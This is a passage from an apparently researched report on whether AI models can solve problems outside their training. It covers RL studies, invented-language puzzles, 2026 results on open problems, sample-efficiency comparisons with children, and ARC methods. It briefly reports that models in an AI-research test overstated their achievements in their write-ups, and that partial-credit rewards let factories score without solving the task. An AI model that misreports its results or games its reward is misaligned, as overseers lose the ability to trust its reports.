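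One of its examples is a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), which gives one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model missed this overlap on its own, but with the borrowed tokens it checked for overlap and got the right answer. The base model could evidently do nearly all of the work, and RL had changed a few decisions. The trained model's first choice may often have been the base model's close second, so those decisions need not have been new to it.

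### Why the experiments disagree

Other groups have found that RL does increase the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. According to Sun and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found this after unusually long training, on tasks where the base model was weak, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues found that, after RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base solved 51% of the puzzles in a set called BoxNet at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. On AIME 2024 the figure fell from 90% to 83%, but that set has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving 27 to solving 25. On AIME 2025 it rose from 23 to 25. The AIME changes are too small to show whether training expanded or reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The BoxNet result is more interesting because the base model solved these puzzles on only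 3.8% of single attempts, which left more room for improvement.

How much RL can discover also depends on the earlier stages of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned to imitate correct solutions to the same questions, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 a great deal, and the RL that followed slightly lowered it. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, so RL had little left to discover.

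*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to a base model with a trillion weights, far larger than the models in most of these studies. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. A researcher who compared versions of the model only from the second phase would conclude that RL never adds anything new. Tang and colleagues also maintain that RL cannot invent a mathematical concept that was missing from the pretraining data. Testing that would require removing a concept from the pretraining data and then trying to recover it through reward alone.

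A rise or fall in pass@k cannot really settle whether an ability is new. Suppose a base model solves a problem on one attempt in 10,000 and RL raises this to one in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) goes from 10% to 64%, so the problem looks newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it. Reweighting rare strategies, the mechanism in Ziheng Cheng and colleagues' theory, can therefore raise or lower pass@1024 by itself.

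Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, any base model would eventually write any solution by chance. The claim that RL only selects among solutions the base model can already produce is therefore trivial unless it comes with a limit on the number of attempts. If a base model would need a billion attempts to find a method that the trained model uses every time, it makes little practical difference whether RL selected the method or created it.

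### Learning an invented language

DELTA includes a cleaner experiment on problems that the base model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. Sun and colleagues based it on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The factory has two kinds of machine. Pullers remove the symbol at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that symbol's colour, while painters add a symbol at the end. In the original game, players arrange the machines on a two-dimensional board. The researchers instead invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

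The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, received a full description of the language in its prompt. It made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time.

The researchers first tried ordinary RL, rewarding the model only for factories that passed every test. The model learned nothing because no attempt earned a reward.

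They then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a factory passed. The model began to improve, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with hardly any factories passing all the tests. A factory that rejects most robots can get a lot of partial credit without checking for the sequence correctly.

Finally, they took the partly trained model and went back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its factories worked. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the model could solve the test puzzles too. The number of attempts helps explain how the model learned from such rare successes. Each step included 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles, so even a success rate of one in 1,000 would have given RL a working factory to reinforce in about half of the steps.

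The group saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-weight model and a second family of puzzles. This is strong evidence against the view that RL can only make a model more consistent at problems it already sometimes solves. The outcome also depended heavily on the details of training, since someone who had stopped after the first attempt, or 400 steps into the last stage, would have reported a failure.

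The result is much weaker evidence that the model found a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues print an attempt from before the training that already includes a plan to build a state machine, a device that tracks how much of the target sequence it has matched so far. This is the right idea and a standard one in computer science. The model got the syntax wrong, and its factory rejected a robot as soon as one symbol did not fit.

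After training, the model's factory responded to a mismatch by returning to an earlier state instead of rejecting the robot. For example, suppose the target is BRRR and the tape is BRBRRR. The old design matches B and R, then rejects the robot because the next symbol is B instead of R. The new design treats that B as the possible start of another match, reads the remaining three Rs and accepts the robot. The model therefore learned to implement a familiar idea correctly in an unfamiliar language.

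This training method stopped working on another family of puzzles, called PREPEND, in which a sequence such as BR must be put at the beginning of the tape, although painters can add symbols only at the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by B and R, and then move the original symbols one at a time from the front to the back. When the marker reaches the front, the factory removes it. The tape RB would become RBYBR, then BYBRR, then YBRRB and finally BRRB.

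The same small model never produced a working factory for PREPEND during training, even with partial credit. A factory that recognises a sequence only has to read the tape once, but one for PREPEND has to use the tape as circular storage. The difference fits the idea that a change of method is especially hard to reach with RL, but PREPEND was also a harder puzzle overall. When the researchers compared four leading models on the whole collection in 2025, only GPT-5 had any real success with the medium-difficulty puzzles, which include PREPEND, and none solved the hardest ones.

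In some cases, practice on a related task could replace partial credit. The model mastered HAS after training first on simple puzzles and then on recognising repeating patterns. It did not master HAS when the second stage was comparing binary numbers instead, although the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. Pattern recognition and HAS both require keeping track of a partial match, so the pattern puzzles probably let the model practise most of the method in advance.

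### Fewer strategies, but sometimes different ones

Scores cannot show whether a model has changed its method, so Ziheng Cheng and colleagues compared the solutions themselves. They took 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. For each question, they collected 16 responses from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from the version trained by RL on mathematics. They then had another language model describe the main strategy in each response and group matching strategies, without telling it which model had written each response.

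On average, the base model used 3.24 different strategies per question and the trained model 2.66. In one programming question, the task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a given distance apart. The base model used three methods. Eight of its responses kept a sorted list and used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range, to find the closest values. All 16 of the trained model's responses used this method.

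Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One question was to find the places where one piece of text occurs within a certain distance of another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. RL can therefore narrow the overall range of strategies and still introduce some that the base model did not use on the same question.

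The 12.7% figure probably overestimates how often a strategy was truly new. If the base model uses a strategy on 5% of its attempts at a question, there is a 44% chance that the strategy will not appear in 16 attempts. A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also have contained some strategies missing from the first. Binary search was not new to this model, since half of its responses to the other programming question used it. After training, the model applied this known technique to a question where the base model had not used it.

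This ability is useful, because much human problem-solving consists of recognising that a known technique fits an unexpected problem. The polynomial in OMEGA is another example, since the substitution has long been part of algebra. But none of these experiments shows a model finding a method that nobody had used before.

### The open problems of 2026

Open research problems are a better test of whether models can find a kind of solution they were never taught, because no training text contains the answer. Models have recently solved some famous ones. One concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition specifies a truth value for three of the statements, and is met if at least one of them has the specified value.

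With n statements there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Better algorithms reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed number δ above zero such that no algorithm can always solve 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. Computer scientists have used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that the result came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The o(n) in the title means the exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

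The models' algorithm was a new method, not just a known solution with different values. Much of the literature in the field assumed that no such algorithm existed, so a model that merely repeated the expectations in its training text would have been unlikely to find one. However, Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Experts could evidently restate the idea in terms they already understood, so the method still made sense within the existing field.

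A month later, mathematicians again used AI to find a proof, this time of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A very wide range of known techniques had already failed on it, so it is unlikely that the problem only needed someone to apply a standard method.

The division of labour is especially clear in a less famous result from the same month, a fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a way to compute one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relays their statement that the main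 ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and explained those ideas.

These results refute any general claim that deep-learning systems cannot find solutions they were never taught. They also make the near-zero scores of small models in 2025 a poor guide to what leading models can do now. But they do not show that models can find such solutions in an unfamiliar domain. The new solutions were in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where developers train their models very heavily. These fields have a huge literature, and a computer can check a formal proof, so they meet both of the conditions under which Chollet and colleagues expect existing methods to succeed.

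Automatic checking also means that a model's rarest ideas can be valuable in mathematics even when its typical ideas are not. If a model has the right idea on one attempt in 100,000, it will almost certainly have it at least once in a million attempts, and a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. One success is enough for an open problem, so it matters less whether RL created an ability or only selected it.

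### Inventing a training method

Language models' training text also includes a lot of machine-learning research, but ideas in this field are much more expensive to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

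The resources needed for each experiment are a more likely explanation for this failure than lack of coverage, which is unconvincing. Every idea needed its own experiment, so the models could not try a million ideas and keep the best. Experimental results are also easier to misread than a proof checker's output, and both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. An agent that misjudges its own results may abandon a good idea or keep working on a bad one.

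Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so coming up with the method was probably not the only difficulty.

The comparison with people is also less direct than the percentages suggest. The human method was a published success, and the comparison leaves out the many ideas that other researchers tried without success. A single researcher with the same budget might have achieved only a small part of the gain. Testing whether models are worse than people at this kind of invention would require giving both the same starting point, money and time.

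## How much experience do models need compared with people?

A model and a researcher given equal money and time would still bring very different amounts of experience to a problem. Sample efficiency is how much performance a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and neural networks have a reputation for being very sample-inefficient. Whether they deserve it depends on what counts as experience: the text used to train a model's weights, the attempts it makes in reinforcement learning, or the examples and actions it needs within a single new task. A model that needed an enormous amount of training text can still learn a new task from very few examples or actions.

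### The words in a childhood

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, by its organisers Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), starts from an estimate that children hear 2–7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. Over 12 years that comes to 24–84 million words, which the paper rounds up to 100 million.

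For comparison, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 25 trillion words:

25 trillion ÷ 100 million = 250,000

The model therefore trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a child encounters by the age of 13. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 190,000 years to read the model's training text. Warstadt and colleagues put the usual gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times, so the gap has grown since the competition began in 2023.

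The ratio is approximate, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. The training set in *Motif 3* (2026) has 12.5 trillion tokens by its developer's method and more than 15 trillion by other methods. More seriously, the child and the model did not learn the same things. A 13-year-old speaks a language or two and knows some school subjects, while the model can also write programs and answer questions about contract law.

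Developers also use more text than they need, because training a small model for longer improves it without making it more expensive to run. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) found that the median conventional model they examined with 1–10 billion weights had trained on 1,040 tokens per weight. A well-known rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation recommends about 20. The factor of 250,000 therefore reflects how much text developers choose to use, which may be far more than a model needs for any particular skill.

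### What a model can learn from 100 million words

BabyLM tests this more directly. Entrants may train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track that corresponds to the first two to five years of childhood. Under the current rules, a model can go through its training text about ten times.

The winning model in the first BabyLM competition beat Llama 2 on the organisers' tests, although Llama 2 had trained on trillions of words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that, by 2025, some entries were about as good at grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They still did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

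The 2026 results are just as uneven. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading models from the 10-million-word track as they stood on 8 September.

| Test | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 67.1–73.1% | 50% |
| Keeping track of objects that move (Entity Tracking) | 16.6–29.4% | about 20% |
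| Judging everyday physical actions (GlobalPIQA) | 36.1–40.7% | 37.5% |

(The 20% assumes five possible answers, as in the 2025 version of the test.)

One of Yang and colleagues' own models had the highest overall score, an average of 42.25 over nine measures. Models trained on 100 million words do somewhat better. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English grammar score posted at the time, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports 59.54% as the best score on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would earn 50%.

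Keeping track of objects requires recognising, for instance, that a key moved from a drawer to a box is now in the box, even though keys are often in drawers. Most five-year-olds can do this after hearing only 10–35 million words. A model can apparently learn a good deal of grammar from that many words, but not much about the world they describe.

Children also see and handle things, and adults answer them, but training models with images or conversation has not helped so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained with images beat the organisers' own models, and that no entry taught by a larger model beat those trained on plain text. This is weak evidence about children, because few teams tried images and looking at captioned pictures is very different from handling objects. Presenting easy text first, rather as parents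 do, has also brought little or no improvement in most attempts.

### Spending computation to save text

Developers have their own reasons to care about sample efficiency. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%. The obvious response is to train on the same text several times. Huang and colleagues use this formula for the value of R passes, where a single pass is worth 1:

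value = 1 + s(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/s))

The number s is larger when repeats lose value more slowly. For a model with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens of text, the fitted law gives s ≈ 7. Four passes over the text are then worth about 3.4 passes of new text, and no number of passes can be worth more than 8. This roughly agrees with earlier experiments, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new text.

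Too many passes over the same text make an ordinary model worse, because it starts to memorise. Kim and colleagues delayed this by penalising large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimate that this approach with 200 million tokens would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. In a more practical test on mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion.

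In the group's next paper, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used another language model to rewrite each document or add explanations to it. This made the original text as useful for training as 1.48 to 1.80 times as much text. The other model had already been trained on a great deal of text, so some of the gain may come from that training, although the researchers think this does not explain all of it.

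In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 million tokens, slightly less than BabyLM's estimate for a childhood. They saved many versions of a model during training, had each new version learn partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. After a total of 960 passes through the text, the combination matched a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much text. It still got only 49% on a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. If the same factor applied to DeepSeek's training set, which nobody has shown, the gap between model and child would shrink from 250,000 times to about 19,000 times.

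### Two hours of Atari

Reinforcement-learning systems learn by trial and error, and the amount of practice they need varies enormously. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2. In a test called Atari 100k, an agent has only 100,000 actions to learn each of 26 old video games. Under the usual rules, which *JEDI* (2026) follows, each action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the agent gets just under two hours of play per game.

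Researchers compare the agent's score with the scores of a random player and a person:

(agent − random) ÷ (person − random)

On this scale, random play scores 0% and the person scores 100%. The mean over all the games can be misleading. An agent from *NASDAQ* (2026) reached 624% in Boxing, 53% in Breakout and 14% in Alien, calculated from the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The mean of these three is 230%, although the agent did much worse than the person in two of the games. The median, 53%, is a better guide to a typical game.

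*DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean score of 156.6% and a median of 71.3%, the best of the six systems it compares. The comparison leaves out EfficientZero, which searches ahead through possible moves and reached a median of 109% in 2021. The best agents are therefore about as good as the human players on a typical game after about the same practice time, so networks do not always need more practice than people. However, the people had also spent years learning to see and to use their hands, while the agents usually start from random weights.

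Many of these agents save experience by learning a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next. They can then practise on its predictions, which takes computation but no further play. Their designers have also helped by improving agents on the same 26 games for years. For example, a player in Freeway scores only by crossing an entire road, which random moves almost never achieve, so DyMoDreamer's designers changed a setting for this game alone to make the agent move less randomly.

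### 346,000 attempts at a factory

The small model that learned Manufactoria, the factory puzzles in an invented language, needed far more attempts. After the warm-up with partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained it for about 450 steps before its success rate jumped:

48 puzzles × 16 attempts × 450 steps = 345,600 attempts

There were 742 training puzzles, so this is about 466 attempts at each. A person making one attempt a minute for eight hours a day would need almost two years. The warm-up required many more attempts on top of that.

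The number is so large partly because the model learned very little from each attempt. The only feedback was whether the whole factory worked, and it almost never did. When at most 1% of attempts succeed, each outcome carries at most about 0.08 bits of information on average, so all 345,600 outcomes together carry at most 28,000 bits, about as much as a page of plain text. A person whose factory failed could watch where the robot went wrong and repair that part, and would probably need far fewer attempts. But this difference is due more to the training procedure than to neural networks, because a model given the error message in its prompt can make repairs too.

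### Slow education, quick lessons

Once a large model is trained, it may need very little experience to learn a new task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used fewer actions than the median person on nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3. Its weights did not change while it played, so everything it learned about a game had to be in its context, meaning the text and images in its input, including its own notes.

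A system that needs trillions of words to train can then learn a game in a few dozen moves, partly because pretraining rewards quick learning. Most documents introduce something new, such as a character's name or a mathematical symbol, and then use it again. A model that picks up the new item after one or two appearances will predict the rest of the document better.

One mechanism that helps a model learn from its prompt is the induction head, a part of the network that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Orlu" once, an induction head can supply "Orlu" the next time "Captain" appears. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that these heads develop only after 2.5–5 billion tokens, roughly 20–40 times BabyLM's budget of 100 million words. They found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn a task from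 examples in the prompt. Children can pick up a new word from a few uses, with far less language experience than induction heads take to develop.

Language models, then, learn quickly within a task because developers first train them on a very large amount of text. Developers only have to do this once per model, because every copy starts with the results of that training, whereas each person has to grow up separately. If people used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a million new tasks, its training would average 25 million words per task, less than a third of the words a person encounters in childhood.

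Models may also be able to gain this ability from less data. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned to work out the meanings of new words from a few examples without training on internet text, though only in a very narrow kind of task.

### Did evolution give people a head start?

One objection to all these comparisons is that a child does not start from nothing. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain, and a fair count would include the experience of all our ancestors. A newborn would then look more like a pretrained model than a network with random weights.

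The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much of the experience gained through evolution, or anything like a training set. It has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

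However, a learning method takes up much less space than the knowledge it produces. For example, the code for training a transformer is tiny compared with the trained model. The genome could easily specify a very good way of learning, along with useful tendencies such as paying attention to faces. So the reply rules out a large store of inherited knowledge, but not a better learning method that evolution found over a very long time. If people have such a method, they really are more sample-efficient, and the objection explains their efficiency rather than disproving it.

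People can also learn skills too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. Most learn to drive within a few dozen hours of practice. But a learner driver can already see, judge speeds and guess what a pedestrian is about to do. Learning to drive is therefore comparable to a pretrained model learning from its context, and does not show that people learn quickly from scratch.

A learner driver has also had much more experience than a word count would suggest. By a rough estimate, each eye sends the brain about a megabyte per second. Over 13 years, at 12 waking hours a day, two eyes would send about 400 terabytes, while 33 trillion tokens of text take up only about 130 terabytes. Much of this visual data is repetitive. Children born blind also learn to talk from a similar number of words, so vision can't be the main reason children need so little language. But it could well explain why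 they know so much more than BabyLM models about keys and boxes.

Language is the best evidence that people need less experience than models to learn. Driving and video games are much weaker evidence, because people come to them with years of earlier learning that nobody has measured.

### Cheaper training is not learning from less

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic improvements reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Developers can reduce computation without reducing the amount of training text, so this estimate doesn't show that the gap in sample efficiency between models and people is closing at the same rate.

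The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × the number of weights used per token × the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, so its training took about 1/33 of the computation that using them all would have required. It was still trained on 33 trillion tokens.

Compute efficiency can improve while sample efficiency gets worse. Suppose one model has 100 billion weights and trains on 2 trillion tokens, and another has 10 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion. If they perform equally well, the smaller model needed half the computation but five times as much text.

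Methods for learning from limited text often use more computation to make up for having less data. Mandal and colleagues made 960 training passes over 100 million tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) hides parts of the input during training, which it says improves data efficiency but requires extra computation.

A method can also reduce both the text and the computation a model needs, but by different amounts. Huang and colleagues tested one that feeds a model's internal results for one token into its processing of the next. When 271-million-weight models trained on 50 different tokens per weight for two passes, the method needed 25% less text than an ordinary transformer to do equally well, although each token took about 1.2 times as much computation. In a separate comparison that fixed the amount of text, the method used up to 48% less computation when text was plentiful.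 With only 12.5 tokens per weight and a budget of two ordinary passes, it needed 8% more computation than the ordinary model.

### Domains with little to learn from

An unknown domain is one with little training data, so low sample efficiency should matter most there. How much it matters depends on how a newcomer can gain experience of the domain.

A newcomer to a field can sometimes learn about it by reading. Suppose a young field has produced 1,000 papers of 10,000 words each, or 10 million words in total. That is the limit for BabyLM's smaller track, and a model trained on nothing else would barely learn English. A pretrained model can already process English and can read the papers in its context. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can take in a million tokens at once, or about 75 of the papers, and would have to search the rest as needed. It could read them much faster than a person could. But if understanding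 the field required changing the model's weights, 10 million words might not be enough. Even the data-efficient experiment on mathematical text used 4 billion tokens, about 30 childhoods' worth of words, and mathematics is already common in pretraining data.

In other domains, people learn mainly by trying things. If someone can write an accurate simulator, a model can make as many attempts as its developer can pay for. At a factory puzzle, 346,000 attempts are affordable. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment that took an hour and cost $100, 346,000 of them would take one laboratory 39 years of continuous work and cost about $35 million.

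A world model could reduce the number of real experiments an agent needs, as it does in Atari. But the agent has to learn the world model from the same few observations, and where the model is wrong, the agent will train on false predictions. In a game, it can discover the error within seconds. But if it is learning to treat a disease with 200 known patients, each of whom takes a year to respond, it may have no chance to try again.

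## Are new methods needed?

When only a few hundred observations are available in a new domain, a developer can hope that broad training in other domains has enabled the model to learn from so few, or can look for a different learning method. Researchers disagree about which is more promising, and did so long before language models existed.

### The case for something new

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus discusses networks that learned to copy binary numbers. A network trained only on even numbers would typically answer 1110 when given 1111, because every number in its training set ended in 0. A person is more likely to infer the rule "copy the input". Marcus argues that learning systems need explicit symbols and variables, so that a rule learned from some values applies to all of them.

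Chollet wants to combine deep learning with program search. The rule of an ARC puzzle can be written as a short program, so a computer could in principle try programs until one turns every example input into the right output. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a network narrows each step to the five most promising operations, only 3,125 programs are left to try. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a laboratory, Ndea, in 2025 to work on this combination.

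In June 2024, before the first reasoning models, François Chollet complained that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the complaint in October 2026. But The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that he came to see the move towards test-time adaptation as a fundamental change of strategy. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues ranked the long written reasoning of newer models alongside the invention of the transformer. They still thought that AGI would need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

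Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. In his view, more practice of the same kind won't make today's models like the second student.

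Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models learn what people would say, when they should be learning the results of their own actions. He wants agents that keep learning from experience for as long as they run. He also said that deep learning has no automatic way to make skills transfer well, and that when skills do transfer, it is because researchers tried many designs and kept the one that worked.

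In a 2022 paper, Yann LeCun proposed an alternative in which a system learns a world model, largely from video, and uses it to plan by predicting the effects of its actions. The model would predict abstract features of a scene, such as where a ball will land, and leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf in the background.

### The case for more of the same

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in May 2025 that existing algorithms would be enough to automate white-collar work, provided developers had enough of the right data. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared RL with the early years of pretraining, when language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly. They generalised much better once the training text covered a broad sample of the internet, and he expects the same to happen as developers widen the range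 of tasks used for RL.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that the field must push scaling as far as possible, but he suspected that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs.

Douglas and Chollet disagree less than they appear to. Douglas makes his forecast conditional on the right data, and Chollet and colleagues also expect existing methods to automate any domain that has enough coverage and a checkable signal. They mainly disagree about how much of what matters falls outside those conditions and what a system can do there.

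All these statements date from before September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ARC Prize Foundation has since responded to that result. According to Faisal, the foundation reported in its results of 4 December that AI had shown over the year that it could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them. The foundation attributes this to the abilities that the games test, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. It thinks the creation of new ideas is still missing. This is a considerable retreat from January, when Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

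### Training on the puzzle itself

The winners of the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights for each new puzzle. Take the earlier made-up puzzle with three examples, in which the rectangle with the most cells turns red. A typical system works like this:

1. It hides the output of one example and uses the other two as demonstrations, which makes a practice puzzle with a known answer. Hiding each example in turn makes three practice puzzles.
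2. It rotates and reflects each one in all eight possible ways and swaps the colours around. With ten colour schemes, the three puzzles become 240. The winning rectangle may now turn green, but it does so in every grid of that version.
3. It freezes the network's weights, attaches a small set of extra ones called an adapter, and trains only the adapter on the practice puzzles.
4. It solves the real test input.
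5. It deletes the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original network.

The adapter is small because it represents the change to a table of weights as the product of two smaller tables. The system replaces a 2,560 × 2,560 table W with W + BA, where B is 2,560 × 256 and A is 256 × 2,560. Training changes only B and A, which together have about 1.3 million entries, a fifth as many as W.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the system built by the 2024 winners, the ARChitects, chose among several candidate grids. It calculated each candidate's probability with the puzzle in different orientations, then multiplied the results. If one candidate has a probability of 0.6 in the original puzzle but only 0.01 after a rotation, and another has 0.3 and 0.2, their products are 0.006 and 0.06, so the system chooses the second. A correct rule should still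 work after a rotation, so multiplying helps filter out lucky guesses, which often don't. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget won the 2025 competition as team NVARC, scoring 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They used a similar design with a network of 4 billion weights, which they first trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples, many of them synthetic. The competition allows 12 hours on four graphics processors for 240 puzzles, which is equivalent to an average of 12 minutes per puzzle on one processor.

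*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) trained a new adapter for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and accuracy rose with the amount of training. In a control where the demonstrations kept the same structure but had wrong outputs, the gain vanished. The adapters must therefore have learned something about each puzzle's rule, rather than only getting the network used to the format.

Test-time training adds a new puzzle's examples to the network's training data, so its success does not refute the common view that networks fail on puzzles far from their training data. The method works only if the new domain provides examples with correct answers. An ARC-AGI-3 game provides none at the start, and neither do most unfamiliar jobs.

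### Networks that start from nothing

The clearest cases of a network handling problems outside its training come from systems with no pretraining. CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built for the 2025 competition, starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's grids. It has 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones.

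Exposure to the puzzles on the internet cannot explain CompressARC's results. By the standard of the strong version of the common view, it succeeded modestly in a domain that its training demonstrably did not cover. However, Liao and Gu did build knowledge into its design. The network treats rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, so it does not have to learn that these changes leave the rule intact.

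Other small networks train only on ARC puzzles. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each puzzle as a problem of turning one image into another. With test-time training, their network solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1, which they describe as close to average human performance. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well above the previous year's winning score, although that score came from the private puzzles. These results suggest that competence on unfamiliar puzzles does not require a vast store of text, and that neural networks can learn abstract rules from little data.

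More variety in the training puzzles doesn't automatically help. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a program that produced 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, and they checked that each rule behaved differently from all the others. Further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the NVARC network's average score on hidden puzzles from 28.96% to 31.72%, but none of the mixtures they tried that included synthetic puzzles did better. The synthetic puzzles may have varied in the wrong ways. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of them, compared with 70% of the public evaluation puzzles. This shows that a developer has to know which kind of variety a new domain requires. It does not count against Amodei's expectation about broad RL, which concerns much larger models.

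### Guess, check and revise

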